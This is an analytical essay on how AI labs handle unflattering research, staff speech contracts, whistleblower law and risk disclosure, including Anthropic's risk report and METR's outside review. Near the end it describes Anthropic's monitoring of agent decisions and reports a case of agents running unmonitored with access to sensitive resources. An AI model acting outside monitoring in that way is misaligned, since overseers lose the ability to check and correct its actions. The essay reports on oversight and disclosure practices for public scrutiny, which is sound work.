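In April 2026 the journalist Jasmine Sun published an essay in the New York Times about AI and jobs. In *notes on AI, labor, and China*, a post in her newsletter jasmi.news, she says the essay took two and a half months and more than 50 interviews. The essay's claims about OpenAI centre on Chris Lehane, the global affairs chief, who joined in April 2024, the month Kokotajlo left. If Kokotajlo was describing what he had seen himself, communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence before Lehane arrived.

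According to Sun (2026), in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, Lehane told a "sunnier economic story" than the company had told before. "Multiple sources" said that he and his team "appeared to deprioritize" research that could produce unflattering results. The research included:

- the environmental impacts of AI
- the gender gap in the use of ChatGPT
- the divide between urban and rural users
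- how ChatGPT guides people's decisions about their careers
- long-run economic forecasts

Sun doesn't say how far any of the five had got, so "deprioritize" could mean that OpenAI turned down a proposal, took people off a half-finished study, or left a complete draft unpublished. Some retellings are more definite than the original. Saunders, in the newsletter essay *AI Politics 13*, writes of "killed studies" and infers that OpenAI had produced long-run forecasts and then chosen not to publish them.

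One employee who had worked with Lehane gave Sun a more damaging account. Whenever someone wrote a paper about a negative side of AI, the employee said, Lehane would reply that the company wouldn't release "something about a problem until we have a solution for it". This implies that more than one paper was finished or nearly finished. But it is a single anonymous recollection, and Sun doesn't connect it to any of the five studies.

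Lehane told Sun on the record that he wanted the economists on the global affairs team to "inform smart public-policy making" and not to do "niche" academic research. "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics," he said. He was disputing the motive, but in the essay he doesn't explain what happened to each of the five subjects.

Lehane's remark to Sun also shows that by March 2026 at least part of OpenAI's economic research belonged to the organisation within the company that lobbies governments. In 2024 that research had belonged to a team that advised the board on the company's readiness for AGI. Google's responsibility staff objected to a similar move later in 2026.

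### The industrial policy paper

Lehane's department had meanwhile started to offer solutions. On 6 April, about three weeks before Sun's essay, OpenAI released a 13-page paper on how to prepare for superintelligence, AI that outperforms the smartest humans. Its proposals include higher taxes on capital, a public fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies, and a shorter working week. OpenAI's announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, also from OpenAI, lists them all and says that the company's policy and research teams developed them together.

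DIGIT quotes the paper's warning that the economic gains might "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI". OpenAI was therefore not trying to suppress all bad news about itself. But the paper also proposed remedies, so the warning would have passed the test that the employee attributed to Lehane.

Several proposals depend on facts that the five lines of study might have supplied. The pairings in this table are an interpretation, and neither OpenAI nor Sun makes them.

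| Line of study | Related proposal by OpenAI | What the study could have added |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental impacts | Build out the electricity grid faster | How much power and water the new demand would take |
| Gender gap in use | A "right to AI", with affordable access and training | Whether women were missing out, and on which uses |
| Urban-rural divide | The same right to AI | Where to spend money on access first |
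| Career guidance by ChatGPT | Help people move into care, teaching and community work | Whether ChatGPT was steering people towards those jobs or away from them |
| Long-run forecasts | Shift taxes from wages towards capital; create the public fund | How quickly wage taxes might shrink and how large the fund would need to be |

The clearest case is a proposal for safety nets that expand automatically. People would first receive existing benefits, then extra cash, training or wage insurance once disruption caused by AI passed a set threshold. Such a law would need a threshold and a way to decide which job losses AI caused. Official statistics count people out of work but are poor at showing whether software took over their tasks. OpenAI's records of what customers ask its models to do would help, although they can't settle the question either, and no statistical office has them.

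OpenAI's researchers may have used unpublished evidence to develop the proposals. If so, legislators received the recommendations without the estimates behind them, and will find it hard to judge whether a 32-hour week is too much or too little. People often make the same complaint about think tanks, but think tanks usually don't own the best data.

The paper had a mixed reception. Fortune (2026) found that many readers questioned how far to trust OpenAI's words and motives. A spokesperson declined to give Sun examples of specific legislation the company supported, but said OpenAI had discussed ideas including the public fund with members of Congress and the Trump administration. OpenAI also invited criticism and had received more than 400 responses by June. It offered research grants of up to $100,000, and up to $1 million in credits for its models, to people who wanted to develop these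 and related ideas. Some of that money could pay for research on the problems as well as the remedies.

### Suppression, priorities or poor research

OpenAI could have put these studies aside for ordinary reasons, such as a shift in resources. Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI had moved resources during this period from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT (Criddle, 2026, *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*). The article is about technical research, but economists need engineers to extract and clean usage data, and those engineers would have been in demand elsewhere.

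A shortage of people could easily explain why a company would give up on long-run forecasting, which is uncertain and could occupy a team for years. It is a weaker explanation for giving up the other subjects. For example, comparing ChatGPT use in cities and the countryside is mostly counting once the data are in order.

Lehane's distinction between applied and theoretical work has a similar weakness. Research on whether a chatbot sends young people into dying professions is highly applied, and so is research on how much electricity data centres use, though a forecast of the economy in 2050 may well be theoretical. Saunders points out that state legislators and local officials were fighting over data centres at the time, using figures from utilities and consultants.

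Doubts about quality are harder to rule out, because nobody outside OpenAI has seen the work. Saunders, who is very critical of the company, concedes that long-run forecasting about such a young technology is premature and that reasonable researchers could object to it. Estimates of environmental damage vary a lot depending on whether they include making the chips. Reviewers might have had similar objections to all five. Google's Jeff Dean made this kind of argument about Timnit Gebru's paper and cited specific errors he saw. Lehane didn't make it in his remarks to Sun, and Kwon didn't make it in his memo. Lehane used the word "niche", which is a complaint about relevance.

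OpenAI did publish evidence that ChatGPT saves time. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it had saved teachers nearly six hours a week. In November 2026, its economists reported on more than 1,800 researchers who had used ChatGPT in a summer pilot. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time*, those surveyed estimated that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI, and OpenAI published the result alongside plans to give more scientists free access. People are not very good at making such estimates. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. A survey like OpenAI's can still be useful, and the company presented the figures as estimates. But if reviewers were rejecting unflattering studies for weak methods, they should have hesitated over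 this one too.

The most serious explanation would be deliberate suppression, in which someone blocks a sound result because it looks bad. The employee's description of Lehane comes close to describing this. To establish it, outsiders would need at least one finished paper, the reviewers' reasons for stopping it, and ideally a flattering paper of similar quality that they approved. None of the four disputes has produced any of this evidence.

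A less dramatic explanation fits the evidence better. OpenAI seems to have developed a strong preference for publishing problems only alongside solutions, and people in global affairs seem to have been able to enforce it. Kwon defended a mild form of this preference in a memo, while the anonymous employee and the former policy researcher both described a stricter one. Those two accounts may not be fully independent, since the same person can talk to several reporters, and anonymous sources are often people who lost the argument, but neither concern applies to Kwon's memo.

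A preference for publishing problems alongside solutions can lead to selective publication, even if every economist on the team is honest and nobody intends to hide anything. A finding that ChatGPT saves teachers time can be published without a solution because it doesn't describe a problem, but a finding that it puts junior staff out of work has to wait until the company agrees on a remedy. Remedies for unemployment involve taxes and benefits, on which executives may disagree for years.

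The gender gap shows how hard it is for an outsider to tell the explanations apart. OpenAI published data on the gap in September 2025, in a study of ChatGPT use that Cunningham co-wrote. Among users whose first names suggested one sex, the share who were probably women had risen from 37% in January 2024 to 52% by July 2025. The study may have come out when it did because the economists needed that long to gather good data, or because a study of the gap became easier to approve once the gap had closed.

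Since its industrial policy paper in April 2026, OpenAI has had solutions to offer for job losses and unequal access to AI. This allows a better test of whether a lack of solutions held back research on those subjects. If it did, researchers should now be able to publish that work, including results that make the company look bad.

### The Economic Research Exchange

OpenAI has since given outside economists a larger role. On 8 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched the Economic Research Exchange, which supports selected researchers in projects on the economic effects of AI. OpenAI had announced another collaboration with outside researchers in July 2025, before Cunningham left, so the Exchange was not just a sudden response to Sun's essay.

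The first group, which OpenAI named in August, covers 14 projects by 19 people at universities in the United States, Europe and Japan. OpenAI doesn't seem to have chosen them for being compliant. Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago, for example, is known for a study of Danish workers that found AI chatbots had made almost no difference to their pay or hours. That finding is reassuring for anyone worried about unemployment, but unwelcome to a company that sells AI as a way to raise productivity.

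An academic with a permanent post also has less to fear from OpenAI than an employee does, because the company can't deny her a promotion if it dislikes her results. Other economists would think less of her if she dropped an inconvenient result. The Exchange is therefore an improvement on leaving all such research to employees in global affairs.

OpenAI still has a good deal of control at the start. It judges proposals partly by their relevance to its own economics team's "priority questions", so an outside proposal on a subject that team treats as niche begins at a disadvantage. Researchers work with data that OpenAI has approved, and the company rules out sharing conversations under any circumstances. That rule protects customers, but it could hinder a study of career advice, which would need to examine what was said in the conversations. OpenAI could address this by running a researcher's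 code on its own systems and returning only totals.

The most important question about any such arrangement is whether the company can delay or stop a paper after seeing the results. It is reasonable for the company to check a paper for private data if it has to do so by a deadline. If it could also approve the conclusions, the professor would be in the same position as Cunningham, though not on OpenAI's payroll. Even a researcher with full freedom to publish has some reason to soften criticism of the company if they hope to get more data from it.

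### Anthropic's unflattering findings

Sun thought Anthropic's researchers seemed less afraid than OpenAI's to publish unfavorable findings alongside favorable ones, and she gave two examples. In January 2026, Anthropic published a paper on the small but growing share of users who hand their most personal and consequential decisions to Claude. These users often regretted it, and one told the model, "You made me do stupid things." In a separate experiment, Anthropic's researchers found that junior engineers who relied on AI to write code didn't finish much faster and did worse on a quiz about the work afterwards.

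Neither result helps Anthropic sell Claude, and the coding experiment concerns the kind of product that earns the company much of its money. Anthropic also published both results without first solving the problem, so it evidently doesn't apply the rule the employee attributed to Lehane, or doesn't apply it consistently. On this narrow point, Anthropic's published record is better than OpenAI's.

Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic publishes everything. As with DeepMind, they don't know how many studies its staff proposed or finished, so two papers could be most of the unflattering results or a small fraction of them. Saunders argues that Anthropic's brand rests partly on publishing bad news, and notes that an internal employee survey became public in April 2026 only through a leak. A company known for warning about AI can gain from a paper showing that people rely on chatbots too much.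 It would gain much less from a memo showing that one of its own safety commitments was unrealistic, or that its lobbying position would cost the public money.

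## What staff may say in public, during and after employment

An employee who has read a memo like that can rarely publish it, and she may not be free to say that the company is wrong. Publication review covers work released under the company's name, but contracts, shares and unwritten office rules also affect what she says personally, and some of them last long after she resigns.

### Secrets and opinions

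Staff at a lab normally sign a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to reveal private information such as a model's design, unpublished test results or the contents of a strategy memo. The duty usually continues after they leave, for as long as the information stays secret. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even true criticism based only on public facts.

A governance researcher who thinks her lab released a model too early would break her confidentiality agreement by posting the unpublished test scores, even if she were polite about everyone involved. If she instead writes that the release was a mistake and cites only the system card, she reveals no secret but may break a non-disparagement agreement. Journalists often call both contracts NDAs, as The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* did when it covered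 a ban on criticism at DeepMind. The difference matters because the usual reason for confidentiality is to protect trade secrets, which doesn't apply to opinions.

Equity can make such promises very expensive to refuse. Labs pay staff partly in shares or similar units, which an employee earns gradually over several years (they "vest"). If she has to sign an exit agreement to keep them, she can stay free to criticise the lab only by giving them up. While a company is private, staff can usually sell only when it arranges a sale, so it can also pressure former employees by excluding them from these sales. Even without such conditions, a former employee who damages the company's reputation may reduce the value of her own equity.

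A non-compete agreement stops a departing employee from joining a rival for a set period. It doesn't restrict speech directly, but the employer can waive or shorten the period, which gives her a reason to stay on good terms. In Britain she may spend some of it on "garden leave", employed and paid but not working, so the rules for current staff still apply to her.

Even without a contract, communications staff influence what people say. One lab researcher said in an online discussion that giving an interview without permission is much more serious than posting a provocative tweet that goes viral. Company press offices often insist on the right to edit podcasts, and hosts who want to interview other people from the same lab have little reason to object. The researcher advised assuming that anyone from a large company who speaks to a big audience is holding something back.

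### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the provision that allowed it and hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. He may have signed them without reading that part, but as chief executive he was responsible for what he signed. Within a few days OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the non-disparagement terms and would not cancel their vested equity.

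OpenAI didn't need to carry out the threat for it to work, because few people would risk most of their savings to find out whether the company was bluffing. The secrecy also meant that outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees were quiet because they had no complaints or because they had signed an agreement not to criticize the company. Praise from former employees was less credible too, since they might not have been free to say anything negative.

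Anthropic, like OpenAI, had included non-disparagement clauses in some agreements with departing staff. One of its co-founders acknowledged this in July 2024, and said that people who had signed them were free to say so and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce the clauses against anyone raising safety concerns. The same month, whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator that OpenAI's contracts had also discouraged staff from reporting problems to the authorities. This accusation is more serious because federal rules forbid companies to obstruct such reports.

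### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and several signed anonymously. *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction* (Robson, 2024) quotes their claim that AI companies have "substantial non-public information" about their systems' capabilities and how well their safeguards work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*, the signatories didn't think the companies could be relied on to share it voluntarily.

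The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- to stop using contracts that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to allow current and former staff to raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

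The last request is the hardest for a lab to accept, because it would let an employee decide that the other channels had failed. The signatories tried to limit this by accepting that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. But a lab would still have to trust the judgement of whichever employee was most eager to publish. The request to end bans on criticism would be much easier for a lab to accept, since it could still keep all its secrets.

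The signatories also argued that existing law was not enough, because ordinary whistleblower protection mostly covers illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Their phrase "risk-related concerns" would cover a worrying forecast or a reckless plan as well as a crime. But the letter was only a request, and a lifetime ban on criticism was still causing trouble more than two years later at DeepMind, where two of the signatories had worked.

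### DeepMind's rules on leaving and speaking

DeepMind's restrictions first attracted wide attention because of their effect on jobs. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that the lab was using paid non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, said desperate employees contacted him every week to ask how to get out of their notice periods and non-competes. Google said it used such terms selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

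A year-long non-compete is meant to make a researcher's technical knowledge less useful to a competitor by the time she can join one. If she also waits until the year is over to speak publicly, what she knows about risk will be less useful to everyone else. California law voids most non-competes, so a researcher in London can face a restriction that a colleague at Google's headquarters doesn't.

In September 2026 a former DeepMind press officer described a past ban on talking publicly about the risk of human extinction. This is one person's account, and the ban can't have bound everyone all the time, because Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both signed a public statement in May 2023 that named extinction as a risk of AI. But a company can let its founders raise a subject while telling other staff to avoid it. Dex Hunter-Torricke, a communications executive who helped DeepMind with its public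 messaging after the release of ChatGPT, criticized the industry's publicity more broadly. After announcing in late 2025 that he had quit, he told TIME, "I only told half the story."

The dispute over non-disparagement terms began with Google's military work. In spring 2026 more than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against a deal with the Pentagon, and several criticised it in the press or on social media, according to Fortune (2026). One was Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in Britain, who complained to Bloomberg that the company had answered staff concerns by encouraging people to trust its leaders, as reported in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal*. So at least some employees were willing to criticise Google under their own names while still working there.

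Liguori left in October over Google's growing involvement in military AI. She then told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for life, and that she had decided to ignore the restriction. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind*, other British employees checked their contracts and found similar clauses. Dozens joined an internal discussion, and some compared the terms to George Orwell's *1984*. The Washington Post, which had reviewed a contract and interviewed two employees, reported the dispute on 3 November.

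A Google executive told staff that the company doesn't apply its ban on criticising the company to former employees. A spokesperson told the Post that Google had recently changed its contracts for new staff so that the ban no longer extends beyond employment. It hasn't changed the old contracts, though employees want it to. The A.V. Club wrote that Google was dropping the whole agreement for new hires, but Radar Digital's more precise account suggests that new staff may still have to avoid criticising the company while they work there.

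Google's assurance is helpful, but it is weaker than a change to the contract. An executive can reverse a policy, and a former employee who relied on something said at work might have to prove that somebody said it. If Google does not intend to enforce the old clauses, it would lose very little by cancelling them. OpenAI formally released its former staff within days of the first reports. One DeepMind employee thought Google had another motive, and told the Post that if the clause wasn't enforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people" (also quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

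Google may have used a broad standard clause for years without thinking about AI safety. Nobody has reported that it sued a former DeepMind researcher for criticism, and Google says it has always encouraged open dialogue about safety. But many staff had to sign the terms to get the job, according to Wilkins, so they could not yet know what they might want to criticise when they promised never to criticise Google.

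### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws override some of these contracts, but only for certain disclosures. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of frontier models may not stop covered employees from reporting dangers or punish them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities create a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must provide a channel for anonymous internal reports.

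SB 53 gives special protection to staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes someone who sets thresholds for biological weapons, but it may not include an economist or someone who forecasts AI progress. The protection doesn't give anyone a right to go to a newspaper. Other California laws protect employees more generally when they report illegal conduct to the authorities.

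British law covers more subjects and sometimes allows a disclosure to the press. A worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing or harm, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to someone's health or safety. A contract term is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. Telling her employer or an official regulator is much safer than telling a journalist. To be protected when she tells a journalist, she must generally have raised the matter already or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. She must also act reasonably and not for personal gain.

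So Google can't use the lifetime clause to stop a DeepMind employee in London from making a protected report of danger, even after she leaves. But Radar Digital notes that the law doesn't protect all public criticism. If she says that Google is moving too fast or shouldn't work with armies, she may have to rely on Google's assurance alone.

The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of EU law in many areas, and since August 2026 it has explicitly included breaches of the AI Act. It also protects former workers, and nobody can sign the protection away. A person may go public if she reports a breach and the authorities fail to act in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public.

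Strategic disagreements mostly fall outside all these laws. The strategy researcher who thinks governments have about a year to prepare would have difficulty using any of them, because her company can usually keep her forecast private legally. To be protected in California, she would have to connect the forecast to a specific danger from her own company's activities. In Britain she could argue that it shows a danger to health or safety, but tribunals look for facts, and a forecast is partly opinion. In the EU she would have to report a breach of the law. Legislators wrote these laws to expose wrongdoing and immediate hazards, and it would be hard to write one that protected every employee who thought her employer had made a bad decision.

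A dispute at Google shows how little whistleblower law can protect staff. Alex Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he sent a proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but nothing came of it before Google signed its deal with the Pentagon. Turner resigned, objecting that the contract didn't restrict the use of Google's AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He thought the restrictions were even weaker than OpenAI's. If the deal was legal, the law would have given him little protection for revealing the negotiations, although the public had good reason to be interested in them.

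A private analysis can come under these laws if it shows that the company misled someone. SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company has told the public that a safeguard works, a memo concluding that it doesn't could therefore be evidence of a violation. Similarly, if an internal forecast contradicted what the company told investors, an employee could report the false statement to the securities regulator, with the forecast as evidence.

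### The employers' case

Labs have good reasons to enforce confidentiality against individuals. An employee may not know which detail in a document would help an attacker, or that the company is already repairing the weakness she wants to expose. A lab with thousands of staff can't let each of them decide what to release, because the one who most underestimates the harm would decide for everyone. Leaks can also make colleagues less candid. Turner seems to have accepted some of these reasons, since he left supporting material out of his essay to protect private conversations.

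Employers can also expect some restraint in public from current staff. If a policy adviser attacks a bill on the day her company endorses it, legislators won't know whom to believe. Requiring staff to say when they are speaking for themselves would solve much of this problem, and a narrower rule could cover the few people who negotiate for the company. Under either rule, a researcher could still say publicly that a safety framework is too weak.

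These reasons are much less convincing once someone has left. Nobody is likely to mistake a former employee for a spokesperson, confidentiality obligations still protect secrets, and the company can sue for defamation over damaging falsehoods. A lifetime ban on criticism mainly adds protection against honest opinions and true statements. It may save a company some embarrassment, but a lab that asks the public to trust its judgement on catastrophic risks has a weak claim to that protection.

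### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X in early September, after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his claim that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped the stakes. He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would be as careful. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, rather than fake.

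Coxon gave up a lot of money by leaving when he did. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. Other employees with the same worries might reasonably wait until their shares vest, so vesting dates may partly determine when staff give public warnings.

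Two people still at Anthropic then supported him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, another research leader there, said he was posting in a personal capacity and wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Anthropic evidently gives some staff a lot of freedom to say alarming things, including about its own lack of a plan, though a junior employee might feel less safe doing so.

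Former DeepMind staff also warned about AI. On 14 September Bilal Chughtai, who had worked there on AGI safety until July, wrote that AI could "kill us all" and that time might be running out, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026). He thought companies could still develop AI safely if they coordinated and slowed down. Josh Engels, another former member of DeepMind's AGI safety team, warned of "immense harm" within five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026). In the remarks Reuters quotes, Chughtai criticised the "manic race between AI companies" and didn't single out Google. He may have thought the race was the real problem, or he may have been concerned about his contract.

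Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had said similar things before Coxon. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something comparably bad, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. In July 2026, more than 1,300 lab employees had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

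Coxon's most useful contribution was to say that many executives and senior researchers at the labs "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Hubinger and Marks confirmed that the fear was real. A legislator who had heard only the careful public statements could now ask a lab's executives whether they agreed with their own staff.

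Coxon's post had over 115 million views by 9 September. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in advanced AI development, with support from Altman and Elon Musk, while President Trump dismissed the industry's call for regulation as a "hoax". Amodei's statement can't be attributed to the resignations alone, because the summer's hacking incidents had already worried people in the industry.

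None of these warnings included the analysis behind them. PBS quotes Coxon's prediction that AI models "will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything", but he gave no test results to support it. Hubinger's 10% could come from a detailed model, a few internal experiments or an overall impression. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a lab such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but most people would refuse to board a plane with those odds. An internal forecast that set out its assumptions would let other experts find the weak ones, which a bare percentage doesn't.

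The companies can release confidential facts whenever it suits them. That same week, at a press briefing about a mathematical result, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. An employee who had posted this the day before the briefing, because she thought the public should know, would probably have broken her contract. Chughtai had very likely seen unpublished results at DeepMind, but readers of his warning can't tell whether those results were what frightened him.

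## Ways to release part of the analysis: summaries, outside assessors and legal duties

A few test results, or a report by an outsider who had read them, would have helped Chughtai's readers judge his warning without seeing everything he had seen at DeepMind. Labs already release parts of their internal work in these ways and several others, and the law now requires them to release some of it.

| Route | Who sees the underlying material | Who chooses the question | Who controls the final text |
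|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen measurements | Nobody outside | The company | The company |
| Redacted report | Usually nobody outside; sometimes a reviewer | The company | The company |
| Outside assessor | The assessor's staff | The assessor, as far as the company agrees | The assessor, but the company can remove confidential material |
| Data access for visiting researchers | Company staff; the researchers see totals | The researchers, once the company accepts them | The researchers, after a company check |
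| Frontier Model Forum | Other member companies | The members | The members, who need not publish anything |
| Disclosure required by law | A regulator sees some of it | Legislators | The company, within limits on what it may remove |

In 2026 Anthropic used several of these routes to answer the same question, how much AI was speeding up its own research.

### Measurements the company chooses

A company reveals the least when it publishes only a few figures about itself. Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that direct evidence from inside the companies is needed. One early figure it gave was that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

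Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what that figure implied. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. But if each line was as good as before, coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output under all the standard economic models he tried. Some of his METR colleagues disagreed. Outsiders had to make an assumption about code quality that Anthropic could check against its own records.

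In September, Anthropic offered three more careful measurements in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They covered how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic produced the figures. To measure AI-led research, the company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then graded the work using the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to work AI does entirely alone. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1%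 in February, but did none of it entirely alone.

Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August. Its real-time monitor blocked about 0.002% of them, or more than 20,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look and passes the 50 or so most urgent to a person. Anthropic warned that the figures on computing power, which covered one week in July, were a poor guide to its overall effort on safety, because safety research generally needs less computing power than training a frontier model.

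Readers can follow the 26% figure over time if Anthropic keeps its method the same, but they can't check whether Claude graded Claude's work fairly or how much the tasks it led mattered. A lab could automate hundreds of routine tasks and still depend on people for the few decisions that determine how good the next model is. Anthropic also chose what to measure, although a company that only wanted to reassure people probably wouldn't have published a jump from 1% to 26% in six months. Anthropic said that outside evaluators would eventually monitor metrics like these.

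### The August risk report

Anthropic had published a much fuller account the month before, in its *Risk Report* (2026) for August, which covered its models as of 15 July. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that he had been sceptical of these reports but had changed his mind because Anthropic revealed a lot that it didn't have to. For example, it disclosed an internal-only model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and a case in which agents had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. His approval depended on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it".

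Readers have no good way to check whether a company was right to withhold evidence. A redaction shows them where something is missing, but a company can also leave evidence out from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February report, notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. Anthropic's report still relied heavily on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

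The omitted detail mattered when METR (2026) reviewed the February report's case that the risk from automated research was very low. METR found that the survey was too small and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It accepted the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would normally make in two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling each researcher's productivity isn't the same, because it would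 have a smaller effect on overall progress.

In the public version, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling, and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported this to investors. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. It gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

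The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but a reader in August would reasonably have thought the company was comfortably below its threshold, when its own staff thought the company might already be above it. Readers of the public report could follow Anthropic's argument and look for contradictions, but they couldn't see how close the estimate was to the threshold.

Mowshowitz points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose Anthropic's board, had the power to request an external review of the report but had not requested one.

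### METR's staff inside Anthropic

An outside assessor can read the private version and tell the public whether the public version matches it. How much the assessor can say depends on its agreement with the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that allowed Anthropic to redact any part of the review or veto it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But they saw only the internal report, not the data behind it.

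On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would work more closely with evaluators, giving them deep access and letting them publish their evidence and conclusions. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work itself, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic had no veto over publication. Anthropic could still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

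METR had by then been studying Anthropic's acceleration for two months. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, who worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

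METR published two documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold. It calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

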